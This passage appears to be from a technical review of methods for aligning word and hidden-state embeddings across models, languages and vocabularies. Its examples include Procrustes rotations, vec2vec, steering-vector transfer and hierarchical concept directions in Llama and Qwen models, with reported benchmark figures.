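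*On Procrustes Analysis in Hyperbolic Space* (2021) extends the method to hyperbolic points. It uses the centroid of each set to find the translation, then finds the rotation. Once both centroids are at the origin, the only transformation left to find is a rotation or reflection about the origin, which acts on page coordinates as it does in flat space. The closed-form solution is exact if the two sets are isometric. With noisy data, one has to decide how much weight to give words near the edge, where a small shift on the page is a large hyperbolic distance.

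Țifrea and colleagues represent each word by a point in each of fifty discs, and the squared distance between two words is a sum over the discs. Swapping two discs for every word therefore leaves all distances unchanged, so the seventh disc of one training run may correspond to the twelfth disc of another. Aligning the runs would require comparing all 2,500 pairs of discs and finding the best one-to-one matching. Choosing the ideal points afresh for each run avoids this, because the order of the discs doesn't affect a sum of heights.

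### How alike separately trained models are

Procrustes analysis always returns a rotation, even for two unrelated embeddings. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that a rotation and uniform rescaling can map one embedding exactly onto the other only if the inner products between centred word vectors are the same in both, up to a common factor.

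Training on the same kind of data doesn't guarantee that two models share the same geometry. The softmax determines a language model's final vectors only up to an invertible linear map. The hidden states inside the models that Murphy and Brostow studied have less freedom, because each layer rescales the state to a standard length before using it. Later layers could compensate for a rotation of all the states, but not for an uneven stretch, which would change the rescaling by a different factor for each state. The angles within each model are therefore meaningful, but they could still differ between models.

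Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the apparent convergence is an artefact, because larger networks get higher similarity scores even without a real match. After correction for this, convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall similarity. Items still had similar close neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

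*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. The study compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 captioned images. It also calculated each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After correction, every pair of models shared more neighbours and more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

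They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference in length gave a weight of 0.39, only 39% of the agreement on neighbours and 35% of the agreement on links remained. Some decline is inevitable under such a rule, but the advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter, which is more informative.

Agreement on neighbours and the spanning tree isn't enough to carry an axis from one model to another. If we bend a straight row of points into a wide horseshoe, each point keeps its neighbours and the spanning tree stays the same. But a straight axis that ordered the whole row now gives the two ends similar readings. A generality axis carries over only if the models agree on directions across the whole vocabulary.

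Murphy and Brostow ran a more direct test of directions. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at that position or later. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words, and steered the receiving model with them. They then compared the effects on about 2,500 words with those of the receiving model's own directions.

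| Map between the models | Correlation, middle layers | Correlation, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whitening, rotation, then the other model's scales | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

These are averages over 56 pairings of language models from different families. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words before fitting, the correlation was zero or slightly below. Correcting the scale along each axis almost closes the gap between the rotation and the best linear map, so most of what the rotation misses is a difference in scale. Whitening both spaces before rotating should therefore help in carrying over a generality axis. Murphy and Brostow didn't test generality itself, and a map could do well on specific words like *elephant* without preserving the order from *animal* to *spaniel*.

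An unconstrained linear map doesn't always beat a rotation. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) carried concept directions into Llama from a collection built with another model, and found that a rotation preserved much of their steering effect, while linear regression gave weaker and less consistent results. A linear map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, about twice as many as a rotation, so it can fit noise more easily. Yet *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used least squares to carry steering vectors between models of different widths, and in most cases they had about the same effect as the originals.

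Transfer between models can work well on average across many concepts and still fail almost completely for some of them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that make a small Gemma model answer in another language and transferred them to a larger one. The vectors kept nearly all of their effect for some languages and almost none for others. Good results for other concepts are therefore weak evidence that a generality axis would transfer.

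### Alignment without shared words

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aligned two models' embeddings of whole texts without using any text that both had embedded. Their method, vec2vec, trains neural networks to translate vectors through a common space. The training has three main goals: translated vectors should be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, a vector translated there and back should return to its starting point, and inner products between vectors should stay the same.

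Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia passages and then used it to translate the vectors of new ones. Between text-only models, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82 to 100% of cases. Some of these models were already compatible without translation, but for most pairs the untranslated vectors did no better than chance. In one pair, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when the training goal of preserving inner products was left out, so the method depends on the two spaces having similar geometry.

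The translation method also has limits. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training text, accuracy for the worst pairs of models was 1%. Accuracy when translating to and from CLIP ranged from 72% to nearly chance. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues had to pick the best of several attempts.

Finding the right text is also easier than preserving its place in an order from general to specific. And because vec2vec's map is nonlinear, it may not keep a straight axis straight. It would be safer to translate the new model's vectors into the old space and read their generality there.

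### Another language

A bilingual dictionary can supply the matching words for two languages. Murphy and Brostow trace the idea to Mikolov and colleagues, who linked the word vectors of two languages with a linear map, and to Xing and colleagues, who restricted the map to a rotation. The map could then carry a generality axis from English to a language that has no WordNet.

A reading of generality should transfer less well between languages whose embeddings differ more. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) carried steering vectors from one language to another within a language model, and found that they worked less well the further apart the model's representations of the two languages were. Those vectors were meant to improve the model's performance, though, not to read generality.

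Saxena and colleagues avoided alignment by training German and English words together on translated sentences, so that both languages share an origin. In their 120-dimensional model, a score based on the norm correlated with the HyperLex ratings at 0.192 for English pairs, 0.120 for German pairs and 0.179 for pairs with one word from each language. The score works almost as well across the two languages as within English, but all three correlations are low.

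Translations have similar norms. Saxena and colleagues list 0.607 for *music* and 0.608 for *Musik*, although the English word is three times as frequent in their text. *Chemistry* and *Chemie* have norms of 0.628 and 0.629. But *Chemiker* (chemist) has a norm of 0.620, which wrongly ranks it as a broader concept than chemistry.

### A smaller vocabulary

Changing the vocabulary can change an axis even if the training text stays the same. In the frequency lists of Țifrea and colleagues, the specific words are those ranked 45,001 to 50,000. With a cut-off of 20,000, they would be the much more common words ranked 15,001 to 20,000. With the full vocabulary of 189,533 words, they would be words that occur little more than a hundred times each. The general words would be the same 5,000 in every case, so the cut-off moves only one end of the axis.

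The WordNet lists can change too, because only words with vectors can serve as reference words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words probably leaves out most of the rare plant and animal names at the bottom of WordNet. Centring and whitening also depend on the vocabulary, since they use an average and a covariance over all its words. For a fair comparison between two models, one should calculate the average and covariance from the words both models share.

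Țifrea and colleagues trained some models on only the 50,000 most frequent words. This also shrinks the tests, because pairs with missing words are dropped. The table shows this for ordinary hundred-dimensional GloVe on four tests that compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings.

| Test | Pairs | Dropped with 50,000 words | Trained on 190,000, larger test | Trained on 190,000, reduced test | Trained on 50,000, reduced test |
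|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare Word | 2,034 | 67.55% | 0.380 | 0.444 | 0.451 |
| WordSim | 353 | 0.84% | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.609 |
| SimLex | 999 | 1.00% | 0.296 | 0.307 | 0.291 |
| SimVerb | 3,500 | 9.85% | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.174 |

On Rare Word, the correlation rises from 0.380 to 0.451 with the smaller vocabulary. About nine-tenths of that gain comes from dropping word pairs from the test, since the model trained on 190,000 words already scores 0.444 on the reduced test. Țifrea and colleagues themselves advise caution with these results.

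On analogy questions, the smaller vocabulary has the opposite effect. The GloVe model trained on 190,000 words answers 59.3% of 19,258 questions correctly, but only 52.8% of the 16,314 that remain with the smaller vocabulary. The scoring likely counted the missing questions as wrong, since the figures otherwise imply that the model got about 96% of them right. A comparison between vocabularies should therefore report how many words are missing and how the scoring treats them.

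The same problem could affect the tests of generality. With 800 WordNet reference words, the models trained on 50,000 words did better on WBLESS than those trained on 190,000 without a head start. Rare words may have added noise to the larger models, or the smaller ones may have had an easier test. Scoring both kinds of model on the pairs they share would settle this, which the counts of dropped pairs can't do because they cover only the similarity and analogy tests.

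### Words made of several tokens

Language models split words into tokens in different ways. If one model has a token for *spaniel* and another splits it into *span* and *iel*, the second model has no single unembedding vector for the word. Averaging the vectors for the two pieces would mix in the meaning of *span*.

One solution is to use only words that are single tokens in every model, as Murphy and Brostow did for five families of models. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, 13,369 passed this test and a few others, such as being in WordNet and having more than three letters. Since tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, the list favours common words, much as a frequency cut-off does. It would be hard to find enough specific reference words in it.

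Another solution is to place the word in a sentence and use a hidden state. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues took the state at the word's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole word. For the name of a category, they averaged the states over all its tokens. Using a hidden state makes it possible to include names like *Babe Ruth*, but the reading then depends on the sentence as well as the word, so all words need the same sentence pattern.

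### Separate hierarchies in one model

Even within one model, a direction that works for animals may not work for cities. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested four language models on hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Given a text such as "Tokyo is part of", the method fits a linear map from the state for *Tokyo* in an earlier layer to the state for *Japan* in a later one. Running the map backwards gives each parent category a direction in the space of its children. Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

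In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct parent's direction had the largest inner product with the child's state in 75% of cases. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parents within each level, the rate fell to 0.7%, so the method detects more than a word's level. They also steered the model by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, for example to make it rate Germany as more likely than France to be the country Paris is part of. Steering worked in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

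Changing the direct parent also affected higher levels. In one example, changing the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco made the model score Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across all edits that should change the country, region and continent together, Llama 3.1 8B scored the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region above the old one in 56% and the new continent above the old one in 63%.

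By default, the method uses 12 maps, one for each step between levels in each domain. Sakata and colleagues also tried sharing maps. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of parents identified correctly, and the second is the share of successful steering attempts.

| Model | One map for everything | One per level, shared by all domains | One per domain, shared by all levels | One per level and domain |
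|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% / 53% | 78% / 53% | 82% / 55% | 84% / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% / 36% | 69% / 38% | 72% / 51% | 75% / 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75% / 48% | 80% / 49% | 81% / 50% | 81% / 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68% / 31% | 63% / 31% | 71% / 35% | 74% / 35% |

Sharing a map across levels reduces performance only a little, while sharing it across domains reduces it more, especially for steering in Llama 3.1 8B. The shared maps were at a slight disadvantage because Sakata and colleagues fitted them on examples that included relations the model didn't know. Every parent still has its own direction under a single map, so the map's success doesn't imply a single generality axis.

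A high reading score doesn't show that a model uses the direction when it produces text, because steering with that direction may still fail. On a set of organisms familiar to all four models, reading identified 80% of parents correctly in Qwen3 14B, but steering worked only 12% of the time. For research topics, the models' states identified 53 to 69% of the parents, but steering worked only 12 to 19% of the time in every model.

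When Sakata and colleagues fitted a map in one domain and applied it in another, the map often still identified parents fairly well, but steering became much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Each domain seems to have its own, largely separate subspace of directions that affect the output. This is a reason to choose reference words from the domain where one wants to use the axis.

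However, the categories are arranged similarly within these subspaces. To compare domains that have no words in common, Sakata and colleagues recorded how clusters merge and loops form as a ball around each point grows, and measured the difference between these records. The difference averaged 1.88 between pairs of the five domains, and 4.87 between a domain and ordinary text or random vectors. But these records contain no labels, so two domains could match closely even if general categories were in the middle of one and at the edge of the other.

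Further training of the same model can also weaken a direction. Sakata and colleagues compared Llama models with versions trained to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained versions, the share of parents identified correctly was only 4 to 5 percentage points lower, but steering success was 7 to 10 points lower.
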